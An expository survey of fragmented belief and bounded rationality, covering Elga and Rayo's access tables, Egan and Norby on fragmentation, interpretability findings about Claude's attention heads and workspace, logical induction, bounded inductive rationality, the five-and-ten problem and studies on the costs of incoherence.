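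Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, build a decision theory on access tables. In their opening case, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, and the answer is on a note beside Watson. Watson should obviously look at the note. Yet the standard theory gives every logical truth a credence of 1, so it implies that Watson is already certain of the answer and that looking would be wasted effort. This is the problem of logical omniscience, the idealisation that an agent knows everything its beliefs imply.

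A natural response is to let Watson have incoherent credences, within some limits. For example, if he understands the word "and", he shouldn't be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo show that we can't require him to respect obvious implications like this one and excuse him from the rest. Suppose each sentence in a long proof obviously implies the next. If Watson respects every step, his credence never falls from one sentence to the next, so it can't be lower for the last sentence than for the first. He therefore respects the implication from the first to the last, however hard it is to see.

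Incoherent credences also make the value of an action depend on its description. A pianist's left ring finger is the second finger from the left and the fourth from the right. If her credences are incoherent, pressing a key with "the second finger from the left" could have a different expected utility from pressing it with "the fourth finger from the right". Ramsey made the same objection to agents who break the laws of probability.

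Elga and Rayo instead give Watson a family of credence functions, each of them coherent and each tied to a choice condition, which is a type of situation in which he has to choose. In condition *c* he should choose the act *f* that maximises

U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P_c(s)

where P_c is the credence function in that row of his table. An agent with only one row follows the ordinary expected-utility rule.

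They also require local coherence. Whenever Watson is attending to two sentences A and B, his credences in that condition must satisfy these rules:

- P(not A) = 1 − P(A)
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
- P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B).

The rules don't cover sentences he isn't attending to. He can respect the first step of a proof in one row and the second step in another, even if no row contains the whole proof. So the theory can require him to be competent at logic without requiring him to know every logical truth.

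A coherent credence function can represent uncertainty about logic only as uncertainty about something else. Elga and Rayo let it range over possible worlds in which words such as "and" work differently, so Watson can doubt a sentence even if the actual meanings of its words guarantee that it is true. This seems to turn ignorance of mathematics into ignorance of language. The logician Gottlob Frege, whose system Bertrand Russell showed to be inconsistent, was wrong about mathematics and not just about words. Elga and Rayo reply that we shouldn't read a person's beliefs off any one row of their table. They say we should ascribe a set of beliefs to Frege if it predicts roughly the same behaviour as his whole table, which makes these as-if beliefs. With mathematical beliefs, most of that behaviour consists of what he says and infers.

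Even local coherence is demanding. Suppose a poker player about to receive a card is thinking about aces and hearts. Her credences are 4/52 for an ace, 13/52 for a heart and 1/52 for the ace of hearts. The second rule requires a credence of exactly 16/52 in "an ace or a heart", and many sensible players wouldn't work that out on the spot. Elga and Rayo, who credit this example to Sinan Dogramaci, accept that their rule is a simplification.

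### Choosing what to think about next

Moriarty's associate now offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true:

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

S stands for "it is sunny", W for "it is windy", and &, ∨ and ¬ for "and", "or" and "not". The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see that at a glance. If his initial credence in it is 0.2, the bet seems to be worth 0.2 × 100 − 5 = £15 to him.

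He decides to look at the parts of the sentence. The first bracket is true exactly when it is sunny, and the last exactly when it is windy. The middle one rules out its being both sunny and windy. After each step, he conditionalizes every row of his access table on what he has just noticed. By the end his credence in the sentence is zero, so he declines the bet.

Elga and Rayo apply the expected-utility rule to Watson's decision whether to think, as they would to any other choice. Suppose Watson expects thinking to settle whether the sentence is true, and counts the effort as a cost of £1. He gives a probability of 0.2 to finding that the sentence is true and gaining £95, and otherwise he will turn the bet down. Thinking first is therefore worth 0.2 × 95 − 1 = £18, more than the £15 he expects from accepting immediately. If the effort would cost him more than £4, he should accept without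 thinking, even though he is certain to lose the bet.

The same rule applies to each step of deliberation. Watson should examine a new part of the sentence, rather than return to an old part or daydream about his childhood, if he expects to learn more from the new part. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that this threatens a regress, since deciding whether to deliberate can itself take deliberation. At some point an agent has to pick an option without first calculating whether more calculation is worthwhile. Their theory differs from logical induction, which describes how a single set of credences can improve with more computation.

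Egan's *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"* (2021) objects that Elga and Rayo ask too much of Watson when they update every row. To refuse the bet, he needs his new insight only in the row he is using. People often learn something in one setting and fail to use it in another, and the theory was meant to describe such failures, among other things.

Egan also describes a mistake that the choice rule doesn't rule out. Suppose a parent has promised to collect the children from school but keeps working because the promise doesn't come to mind. Working follows from the fragment the parent is using, since it maximises expected utility given that information, but the parent is using the wrong fragment. A fragmented agent therefore needs a reliable way to bring up the right information for each choice, which an agent with one belief state doesn't need. For example,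 someone driving in Baltimore can safely leave her beliefs about New Brunswick unused, but she will get lost if she can't bring up her beliefs about Baltimore.

### When a divided mind does better

All these examples involve people with limited memory and attention, but Egan argued in 2008 that even an agent with unlimited processing power wouldn't always do better to combine its fragments. Some of our beliefs come from unreliable mechanisms that produce them immediately, as perception does. An agent that can't switch such a mechanism off may do better to confine its results to a few uses, so that they don't affect everything else it thinks and does.

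Suppose a high reading on the repair robot's vibration gauge makes a faulty pump 80 per cent likely, but a software defect turns every high reading straight into a credence of 0.99. The robot must decide whether to replace the pump and whether to drain the cooling system. If the engineer is again worth 5, the robot should replace the pump at a credence of either 0.8 or 0.99. Draining the system gains 10 if the pump is faulty and loses 100 if it is not.

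| Credence the robot uses | Expected utility of draining the system | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.9 | Drains it |
| 0.8 | −12 | Leaves it alone |

A robot that uses 0.99 for every decision drains the system after each high reading and loses 12 on average. A divided robot could use 0.99 to choose repairs and a separate estimate of 0.8, taken from its maintenance records, to decide whether to drain. Its two credences conflict, but it makes the better choice in both decisions. A faster processor wouldn't help the undivided robot, because the robot would only draw more conclusions from the same bad estimate.

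A robot with a single credence of 0.8 would choose just as well. But Egan compares the fragmented state an agent could be in with the unified state it would actually end up in, given its faulty mechanism. If the agent could repair the mechanism, or correct each result before using it, it would no longer have this reason to stay fragmented.

Egan suggests that some philosophical beliefs may also be best kept separate from ordinary ones. Someone convinced in a seminar that nothing causes anything might let that belief guide what she says there, but rely on her ordinary beliefs when she plays billiards afterwards.

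### Whether fragments explain anything

In *Against fragmentation*, Aaron Norby doubts that fragments correspond to anything in the mind. Whether a person remembers something depends on how recently she recalled it, how often she has rehearsed it and which cues are present. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it after seeing the letters "Sal". Different memories need different cues, even within a single memory system. A picture of an octopus may bring back facts about octopuses but none about spiders, although the brain stores both with its other knowledge of animals. The boundaries between fragments would therefore cut across the divisions psychologists have found.

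A defender can say that fragments are only a useful way to describe behaviour. Norby replies that the description is uninformative. It says that someone will act on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active, but calling a fragment active just means that she is disposed to act as if its contents were true. If psychologists discover when people use particular beliefs, those discoveries will explain the behaviour and we can drop the fragments.

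A weaker claim is that anyone who believes something acts on it in some circumstances. Norby thinks this fails to distinguish belief from pretence or politeness. Suppose someone says the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. A listener who knows the tooth isn't gold may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving, and so act as if the tooth were gold without believing it.

The charge of emptiness is serious, because an observer who is allowed to add a row to an access table for every choice can fit any behaviour. Elga and Rayo accept this, and say that a table should have enough rows to account for most of an agent's choices but few enough to describe them systematically. They don't require the rows to match parts of the brain, so that creatures with very different minds can count as having the same information.

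Their answer makes the theory testable. If Lewis on the train is using a map on which the tracks run north–south, he should point along the tracks for north and expect the evening sun to come in through a side window. If he expects it from directly ahead or behind, the observer needs another row in the table. We learn something about him if two rows correctly predict twenty choices, but not if it takes twenty rows to do so. Norby's point about politeness is less damaging here. Bratman's planner also takes some things for granted only for certain purposes, and an agent can act well on such assumptions whether or not they count as beliefs.

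### Plans that need two fragments at once

Fragments work well as long as each task needs only one of them. Egan describes a friend who was watching a film when a thunderstorm cut off the power to the house. The friend went upstairs to turn on the computer and check his email instead. He knew that the power was out and that computers need electricity, but he didn't put the two facts together. They were consistent, so a moment's thought would have been enough to combine them.

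Lewis's fragments are harder to combine, because no possible layout makes both correct. Suppose that on the train he arranges to meet a friend at the northern end of Nassau Street, using a map on which the street runs north–south. When he reaches the street, he switches to the other map, on which it runs east–west and has no northern end. Each fragment is coherent, and each choice he makes may be the best one according to the fragment he is using at the time, but he can't carry out the plan.

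Under the fragmented choice rule, an agent chooses according to the row for its present situation, so the rule doesn't cover a plan like this, which starts in one row and ends in another. Lewis could avoid the problem by using one map from the time he makes the plan until he has carried it out. That would amount to Bratman's consistency requirement, limited to the beliefs the plan depends on. Otherwise he has to notice the conflict and resolve it, which Egan calls defragmentation. Egan thinks it is usually better to compare the evidence for the conflicting beliefs and give up the weaker one, but says that philosophers have worked out little of the general theory.

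### How Claude judges that bananas are yellow

A language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, may also use different information for different purposes. *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, an article in The Decoder, reported that Anthropic's model Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. In the article, Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compares the model to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another. He suggests that it makes no sense to ask which food the book really prefers.

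The finding appears to come from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., July 2025), which Batson co-authored. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a yes-or-no question about whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", and when they changed "yellow" to "red", it answered "No". They found no clear evidence of the method they had expected, in which the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question.

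They found that the work depended on attention heads, which are components that move information from one part of a text to another. Some, which they call concordance heads, responded when the colour fitted the banana, and others, called discordance heads, responded when it didn't. To check that the heads affected the answer, the researchers kept the question about a yellow banana but weakened the model's internal signal for "yellow" and added one for "red". The concordance heads became less active, the discordance heads became more active, and the answer changed to "No". Amplifying the output of a single head could change an answer.

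The same heads helped the model check sums. When asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the model seemed to use the fact that 18 and 23 are five apart, without first adding 18 and 5. Kamath and colleagues conclude that checking an answer and computing one involve different mechanisms, which agrees with other researchers' results on open models.

This looks like Lucille's case, in which one question lets her check a name and another requires her to produce it. It also bears on Norby's first objection, because researchers found the division between checking and computing inside the system, and it seems to hold for both fruit and arithmetic. But the experiment doesn't establish the press account's claim that the mechanisms are unconnected. The heads respond to a match between the model's representations of "banana" and "yellow", and the model may use the same representations to name the colour. Separate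 mechanisms can also agree. In this example both lead to the right answer, whereas a fragmented agent has information for one purpose that it lacks for another.

### A shared workspace

Other research at Anthropic suggests that some of a model's information is available for many purposes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) draws on global workspace theory. According to this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run separately, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning once it enters a workspace that all of them can read.

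A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. To read these lists, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the list at a given layer would alter the final layer's output, at that point in the text and later. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts, so that it reflected what the model was generally ready to say and not what one text happened to call for. If *h* is the list of numbers at some layer and *J* is the averaged effect, the scores for the words in the model's vocabulary are

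softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where *W* converts the final list into word scores, norm rescales the list, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words show what the model has ready to put into words at that layer, even if it never says them. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared among the scores, although neither was in the request or the reply.

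The researchers use the name "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that these words identify. Only a few words are strongly active in it at a time, and it behaves like a workspace mainly in the middle layers. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. With the J-space blocked, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but struggled with more complex reasoning.

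This kind of sharing makes some contradictions less likely. If the model takes the capital and the currency from the same active "France", its two answers will be about the same country. If "Italy" is active by mistake, the answers will still agree with each other, but both will be about the wrong country.

It doesn't follow that the model has one coherent belief state. The word scores add up to 1, but they measure how ready the model is to say each word, and a model can be ready to say "France" because it has just ruled France out. Simple facts can also reach the model's output without passing through the workspace, and a judgement about bananas may do the same. Gurnee and colleagues say their method captures the workspace only approximately, because it finds only concepts that match single items in the model's vocabulary. They don't claim that the model reproduces the brain's whole arrangement,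 in which signals loop back to the specialised processes. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory, report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic was still revising Gurnee and colleagues' paper while they wrote their commentary, partly in response to their questions.

Above all, what enters the workspace depends on the prompt. One wording might bring up a fact that another doesn't, just as Lucille's memory depends on the question. Global workspace theory was first proposed for people, who can have a single workspace and still have two maps of Princeton. To find out how often a prompt's wording affects which facts a model uses, researchers would have to compare its answers and choices across many prompts, as some tests of language models' consistency do.

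## Reasoners who cannot work out everything their beliefs imply

Lewis could have noticed the conflict between his two maps of Princeton with a little thought, but some consequences of an agent's beliefs would take centuries to calculate. Coherence requires credences to fit these consequences too, so no real agent is fully coherent. Researchers have therefore looked for standards that a reasoner with limited computing time could meet, first for its credences and then for its choices.

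### Why coherence requires logical omniscience

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd decimal digit of π might reasonably have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, since there are ten possible digits. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Logical Induction* to show that the rules of probability forbid her credence. If one claim implies another, a coherent agent must be at least as confident of the second as of the first. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every claim implies it, including the claim that 1 + 1 = 2. She must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applies to the opposite claim, and her credence in a 7 must be 0. She can't tell whether the coherent credence is 1 or 0 without doing the calculation.

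An agent with fully coherent credences would therefore need logical omniscience. It would have to know every digit of π and the answer to every mathematical question that a proof can settle.

A reasoner can work out the digit by thinking alone, but she has to look to find out how a tossed coin landed. Conditionalization describes how she should respond to what she sees. It gives no guidance on learning by thinking, because a coherent agent would already know the digit.

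The sure-loss argument also rests on the unreasonable expectation that reasoners can work out everything their beliefs imply. A bookmaker who has to price a bet on a mathematical statement is certain to lose money to anyone who has worked out the answer, even if her only failing is that she hasn't done a long calculation.

One response, which the philosopher Ian Hacking explored in 1967, is to require her to respect an implication only after someone has proved it. But this doesn't settle whether her credence before then should be, say, 0.1 or 0.9. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes more generally that we can't expect estimates from limited computation to follow the laws of probability, because following those laws takes computation.

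### Credences as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard, logical induction, for a reasoner that revises its credences as it gets more time to think. They define it using an imaginary market.

For each sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, the market offers a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each ticket and has to buy or sell at that price. As in de Finetti's argument, the price is the reasoner's credence in the sentence. A slow but reliable theorem-prover adds sentences to a list of established truths. On day *n*, the list might contain every sentence with a proof of at most *n* characters.

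A trader is a rule that takes the day's number and the prices so far and returns orders to buy and sell tickets. The rule must be efficiently computable, which here means that the time to compute the orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

We measure a trader's success by working out what its cash and tickets would be worth under every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits what the theorem-prover has established so far. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. The lower limit excludes traders who profit only by taking larger and larger risks.

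The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the theorem-prover takes ten days to prove the sentence, the trader never risks more than $5. After that, each new ticket still costs 50 cents but is worth $1, so the trader's profit grows without limit. The reasoner fails the test unless it raises its price.

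Traders can also exploit a conflict between prices without knowing which sentences are true. In one of the paper's examples, the theorem-prover proves that at least one of two sentences is true but can never prove either one individually. Tickets on the two sentences are priced at 20 and 30 cents. A trader who buys ten tickets on each spends $5 and holds tickets worth at least $10. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

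The woman with a credence of 0.1 in a 7 can pass this test. A trader with the right answer built into it can win only a limited amount from her on that one digit. To make an unlimited profit from digits of π, a trader would need an efficient way to predict digit after digit. Logical induction therefore requires a reasoner to correct only the mistakes that an efficient method could keep exploiting.

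### How to find the prices

The market needs one more rule because sentences can be about the market itself, such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today". If its price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it; otherwise it is false and they should sell. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the reasoner with no stable price.

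Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there must be a price in between at which it does neither, and the reasoner can use that price.

They use this fact to construct a logical inductor. Each day, the reasoner combines the orders of a growing list of traders, giving less weight to those further down the list and stopping each from spending more than its budget. It then searches for prices at which the combined orders can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The possible gains shrink so quickly from day to day that their total stays limited. If any trader could exploit the prices, the combination would exploit them too, so no trader can.

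### Guarantees in the limit and on a given day

The price of every sentence eventually settles down. If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents each time. The prices the market settles on are fully coherent. They are $1 for provable sentences, $0 for refutable ones, and something in between for sentences that the theorem-prover can neither prove nor refute.

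Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee. A reasoner could give a credence of 1 to each of two conflicting claims about a calculation until the calculation finished, then correct itself. Logical inductors do better. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but each run takes much longer than the last. On day *n*, the reasoner sets prices for the three possible outputs of run *n*. If those prices kept adding up to well over 1, a trader could exploit them by selling a ticket on each output. So as *n* grows, the sum of the three prices on day *n* must approach 1, even if run *n* won't finish for years.

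The same holds for more complicated relationships, as long as an efficient program can list the sentences involved. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the reasoner's credences in each group will eventually add up to about 3, even if it can't tell which three are true. And if nobody can efficiently predict very late digits of π, its credence that such a digit is a 7 will approach 0.1.

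None of this guarantees anything about a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains a logical inductor even if all its credences are set to 0 on day 23. On that day, it has a credence of 0 in every claim and in every claim's negation. Traders can make only a limited profit from the error. The theorem would not help an agent that had to make an important decision on day 23.

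We also can't calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, and return a date after which the sentence's price would always be within that margin of 1 if the sentence were provable. We could then test whether a sentence was provable, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1 and so, for a small enough margin, would be outside the margin at some point after the date. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are provable, so no program can calculate these dates.

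Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm, a logical inductor, is too inefficient for practical use. It also works through all possible sentences and can't give priority to the ones that matter for a decision, whereas Watson, in Elga and Rayo's example, can choose to examine the sentence he is about to bet on.

### Judging choices instead of credences

A theory of credences still needs a rule linking beliefs to actions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) report in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that the obvious option, putting a logical inductor's credences into the expected-utility rule, fails because the agent must also judge what would happen if it took an action it isn't going to take. They instead evaluate the agent's choices directly.

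Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks one of a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is rational, in their sense, if it meets two conditions:

- Its estimates are not too high on average in the long run.
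- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose one option pays the value of some very late binary digit of π, which the agent can't predict better than chance. The other pays a sure amount that alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. The agent does best by choosing the digit when the sure payment is 0.3 and the sure payment when it is 0.6. This earns 0.55 on average, compared with 0.5 for always choosing the digit and 0.45 for always choosing the sure payment. Three hypotheses show how the conditions work.

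| Recommendation | Promise | Average reward when tested | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure payment | 0.3 or 0.6, whichever is on offer | The same as the promise | Its estimate must eventually be at least this high |
| Take the digit | 0.49 | 0.5 | Its estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 |
| Take the digit | 0.9 | 0.5 | It can reject the hypothesis, but must keep testing it |

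Other hypotheses promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on for the digit. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 when the sure payment is 0.3 and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6, for an average of at least 0.55. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, its rewards must also average at least 0.55, which it can achieve only by learning the best policy.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction for each decision. Every hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that overestimate rewards run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance from time to time so that it can be tested again.

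This theory departs further from coherence than logical induction does. The agent doesn't need a credence in any claim about π. It estimates only the reward for the option it takes, and those estimates don't have to fit together as probabilities do. It could even have incoherent credences and still meet both conditions, as long as those credences didn't affect its choices. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion would imply coherence.

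Even so, the agent gets much of the protection that coherence is supposed to provide. If one option always guarantees a reward of at least 0.5, and an efficient program can identify that option, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least 0.5. Nobody can keep taking money from the agent when it could have taken a sure payment instead.

Like logical induction, the theory has only long-run guarantees, so it can't guide a single bet on an unproved conjecture. Its criterion also counts only the immediate reward of each choice, so an agent could meet it while repeatedly making choices that leave it with worse options later.

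### Choices that depend on the agent's own choice

Logical omniscience causes a different problem when an agent's prospects depend on what the agent itself will do. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that can take either a guaranteed 0.5 or a box. The box contains 1 if the agent's program, run on this same decision, takes the 0.5, and is empty otherwise.

An omniscient agent would know what its program does. If it knew that it would take the 0.5, it would also know that the box contained 1, so it should take the box. If it knew that it would take the box, it would know that the box was empty, so it should take the 0.5. No agent can therefore both know its choice and choose the better option, and a faster computer would not remove the contradiction.

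An agent that meets Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion learns to take the 0.5 almost every time. One hypothesis recommends taking the 0.5 and predicts a reward of 0.5, which is always correct. The box is empty whenever the agent takes it. The agent never has to calculate what the box contains when it takes the 0.5 instead, because the criterion counts only the rewards the agent receives.

### The five-and-ten problem

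In the box example, no consistent set of beliefs would lead an omniscient agent to the better option. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, discuss a case in which an agent's beliefs are entirely consistent and it chooses badly because of them. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and money is all it cares about. It can read its own program and the program for its world. Its own program has three lines:

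1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* are 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

The world's program pays the agent the amount it takes. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the five, even though it seems that it should never find a proof with *x* greater than *y* and should therefore take the ten.

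Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable. Then the agent finds a proof and takes the five, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The world pays it 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
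4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the two programs, so the agent can prove this too.
5. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a system of this kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S.
6. So S is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

Step 5 is the surprising one. With □ for "it is provable that", Löb's theorem is

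□(□S → S) → □S

The agent never contradicts itself. S is true, the proof is valid, and the agent follows its rule for what to do after proving S. It believes that if it takes the ten, it will get nothing, which is true only because it doesn't take the ten. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since an agent with too little time to find the proof would have taken the ten.

The example is somewhat contrived, because the program takes the ten by default and needs a proof only to take the five. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof of what each action leads to, starting with the shortest, and takes the better action. In this simple world, it quickly proves that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10, so it takes the ten. If someone replaces the world's program with one that behaves identically but is hard to predict, the proof of these payoffs becomes much longer, while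 the misleading proof stays about the same length. The agent may then find the misleading proof first.

### The same mistake with probabilities

An agent with credences instead of proofs can make a similar mistake. Under Jeffrey's version of the expected-utility rule, it judges the ten by its credences on the supposition that it takes the ten. If it is certain that it will take the five, then

P(gets 10 | takes the ten) = P(takes the ten and gets 10) ÷ P(takes the ten) = 0 ÷ 0

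which has no value. Coherence therefore doesn't constrain what the agent expects from the ten.

Making the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do does not always solve this. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Suppose the left-hand path is worth 5, and the right-hand path is worth 10 to a working agent but 0 to a damaged one, which would crash. The agent has a credence of 0.999 that it will go left and 0.001 that it will be damaged and go right. Conditional on going right, it is certain to be damaged, so it values going right at 0 and going left at 5, and it goes left.

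The agent's credences are coherent, and they are accurate because it does go right only when damaged. It can update correctly on everything it sees, and its action follows from its beliefs under Jeffrey's rule. It therefore meets all three of decision theory's requirements and still gives up 5 on every trip. Because it never goes right when undamaged, it also never gathers the evidence that would change its mind.

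Savage's version of the rule would avoid this mistake if the agent had a table of what each act leads to in each state of the world. The table would show that going right is worth 10 to an undamaged agent. But somebody has to supply the table, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that we can write one easily because we look at the problem from outside and have already separated the agent from its world. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about has to make that separation itself, and they say nobody yet knows how to do this in general. People presumably make the separation somehow, since they have no trouble taking the $10.

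The difficulty remains even if we drop the assumption of logical omniscience, that an agent knows everything its beliefs imply. Without it, the agent can still predict confidently, from habit, what it is about to do.

### Trying the other option

One repair, called epsilon-exploration, is to give the agent a small probability (epsilon) of taking an action it would not otherwise choose. If the agent faces the five-and-ten choice repeatedly, it will sometimes take the ten and see that it gets 10. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a simple rule for this, under which an agent that is too sure of its next action takes a different one.

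Exploration lowers the agent's average reward even after it has learned which action is better. If it takes the five once in every hundred rounds, it averages 9.95 instead of 10. The loss is greater if some of the actions are dangerous. If an action lost 100 and the agent tried it once in every hundred choices, the agent would lose 1 per choice on average.

Exploration can also mislead an agent, because doing something once at random may have different results from doing it as a rule. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's program and won't hire anyone disposed to steal. A single unpredictable theft might go well for the agent, since the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it and might dismiss it as an anomaly. The agent could then conclude that stealing is worthwhile. But if stealing were its normal policy, the interviewer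 would see that in its program and turn it down.

Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion also makes an agent try things, though it doesn't require the agent to act at random. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten choice repeatedly, with the payoffs scaled to 0.5 and 1. If it always takes the five and expects 0.5, the hypothesis that recommends the ten keeps predicting a higher payoff of 1. The agent has to test that hypothesis, finds that the prediction is correct, and learns to take the ten. This works because the agent can still choose again after testing a hypothesis that turns out to be wrong. Many agents can make mistakes that leave them unable to choose again.

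### Actions as self-fulfilling predictions

All these theories separate an agent's beliefs from the step that selects an action. An informal proposal in agent foundations removes the separation by treating an action as a kind of belief. Some beliefs help make themselves true, as a nervous speaker who expects to be calm may become calmer. The proposal treats an action as the extreme case, a prediction that comes true because something carries it out. For example, when someone expects her arm to rise, her nervous system raises it. The idea comes partly from active inference, a neuroscience theory that some of the brain's predictions control its actions.

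It follows that believing an action is good isn't enough to produce it. A student may be convinced that she should revise tonight, but she won't revise unless she also predicts that she will. That prediction depends on her reasons for revising, her habits, her memories of earlier evenings and her idea of what sort of person she is. The proposal can therefore explain procrastination, which is puzzling if people do whatever they judge best. Bratman's cyclist can intend to stop at the bookshop without believing that he will. On this proposal, he is likely to ride past because he lacks that belief.

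A goal, in turn, is a credence that gets pushed upward. Suppose the student thinks she has a 0.8 chance of passing her exam if she revises and 0.3 if she doesn't, and her credence that she will revise is 0.4. Her credence in passing is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. If we fix her credence in passing at 0.7, raising her credence in revising to 0.8 makes her beliefs consistent again. Since her predictions about her own actions come true, she becomes more likely to revise.

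However, a fixed credence is a crude way to represent a goal. If passing is all that matters, she should revise with probability 1, not 0.8. If we fix her credence in passing at 0.9, no prediction about revising will make her beliefs consistent. She would have to change another belief, perhaps by persuading herself that the exam is easy.

The proposal therefore replaces the fixed number with a weak upward pull. Evidence about past exams holds the 0.8 and the 0.3 in place, but her credence in revising is free to move, because any value it takes will turn out to be right. The pull can raise that credence almost to 1, which brings her credence in passing up to about 0.8. The weaker the pull is compared with the evidence, the less it distorts her other beliefs.

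The best objection is that an agent can have several self-fulfilling sets of beliefs, and nothing ensures that it will reach a good one. A student who is sure she won't revise doesn't, and her beliefs are as coherent and accurate as those of a student who is sure she will revise and does. Demski describes an agent that finds every self-fulfilling set and adopts the one with the highest utility. But this reintroduces a separate step for choosing the best option, which brings back the five-and-ten problem. The agent would also have to find all the sets first.

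A gentle pull doesn't solve the problem either, because it moves the agent's predictions in the right direction only if the agent is right about what each action would lead to. The agent in the five-and-ten problem believes that taking the ten would leave it with nothing. Raising its credence that it will have money therefore makes it more confident that it will take the five, and so it does. One suggestion is to let the agent explore a hypothetical action without interference from its existing beliefs about itself, then gradually shift its beliefs towards the better outcome. But that requires a sound way of reasoning about actions it expects not to take, which the five-and-ten agent lacks.

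## How much inconsistency costs

Every real agent has limited time, so none can be fully coherent. The sure-loss argument proves that incoherent credences can cost an agent money, but not how often they do or how much. Psychologists have looked for such losses in people, and philosophers and statisticians have calculated how large they could be.

### The search for costs

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked for evidence that inconsistency harms people. They use "coherence" to cover any rule of internal consistency from logic, probability theory or decision theory. They searched a database of research articles for studies of people breaking these rules, and checked whether the studies had found any harm, such as lost money, worse health or less accurate beliefs.

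| Inconsistency | Articles | Evidence of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A | 107 | No case of anyone repeatedly losing money this way |
| Choosing one option but putting a higher price on the other | 1,036 | Four studies tested for costs |
| Switching between two options because a third is added | 200 | None |
| Choosing differently when the same facts have different wording | 11, plus 237 that cited an earlier review | Indirect costs in a few studies of negotiation |

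The second kind is called a preference reversal. Suppose someone chooses lottery ticket A over ticket B, but says A is worth $3 to her and B $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, which she prefers, and buy A back for $3. She is then $2 poorer and has no ticket.

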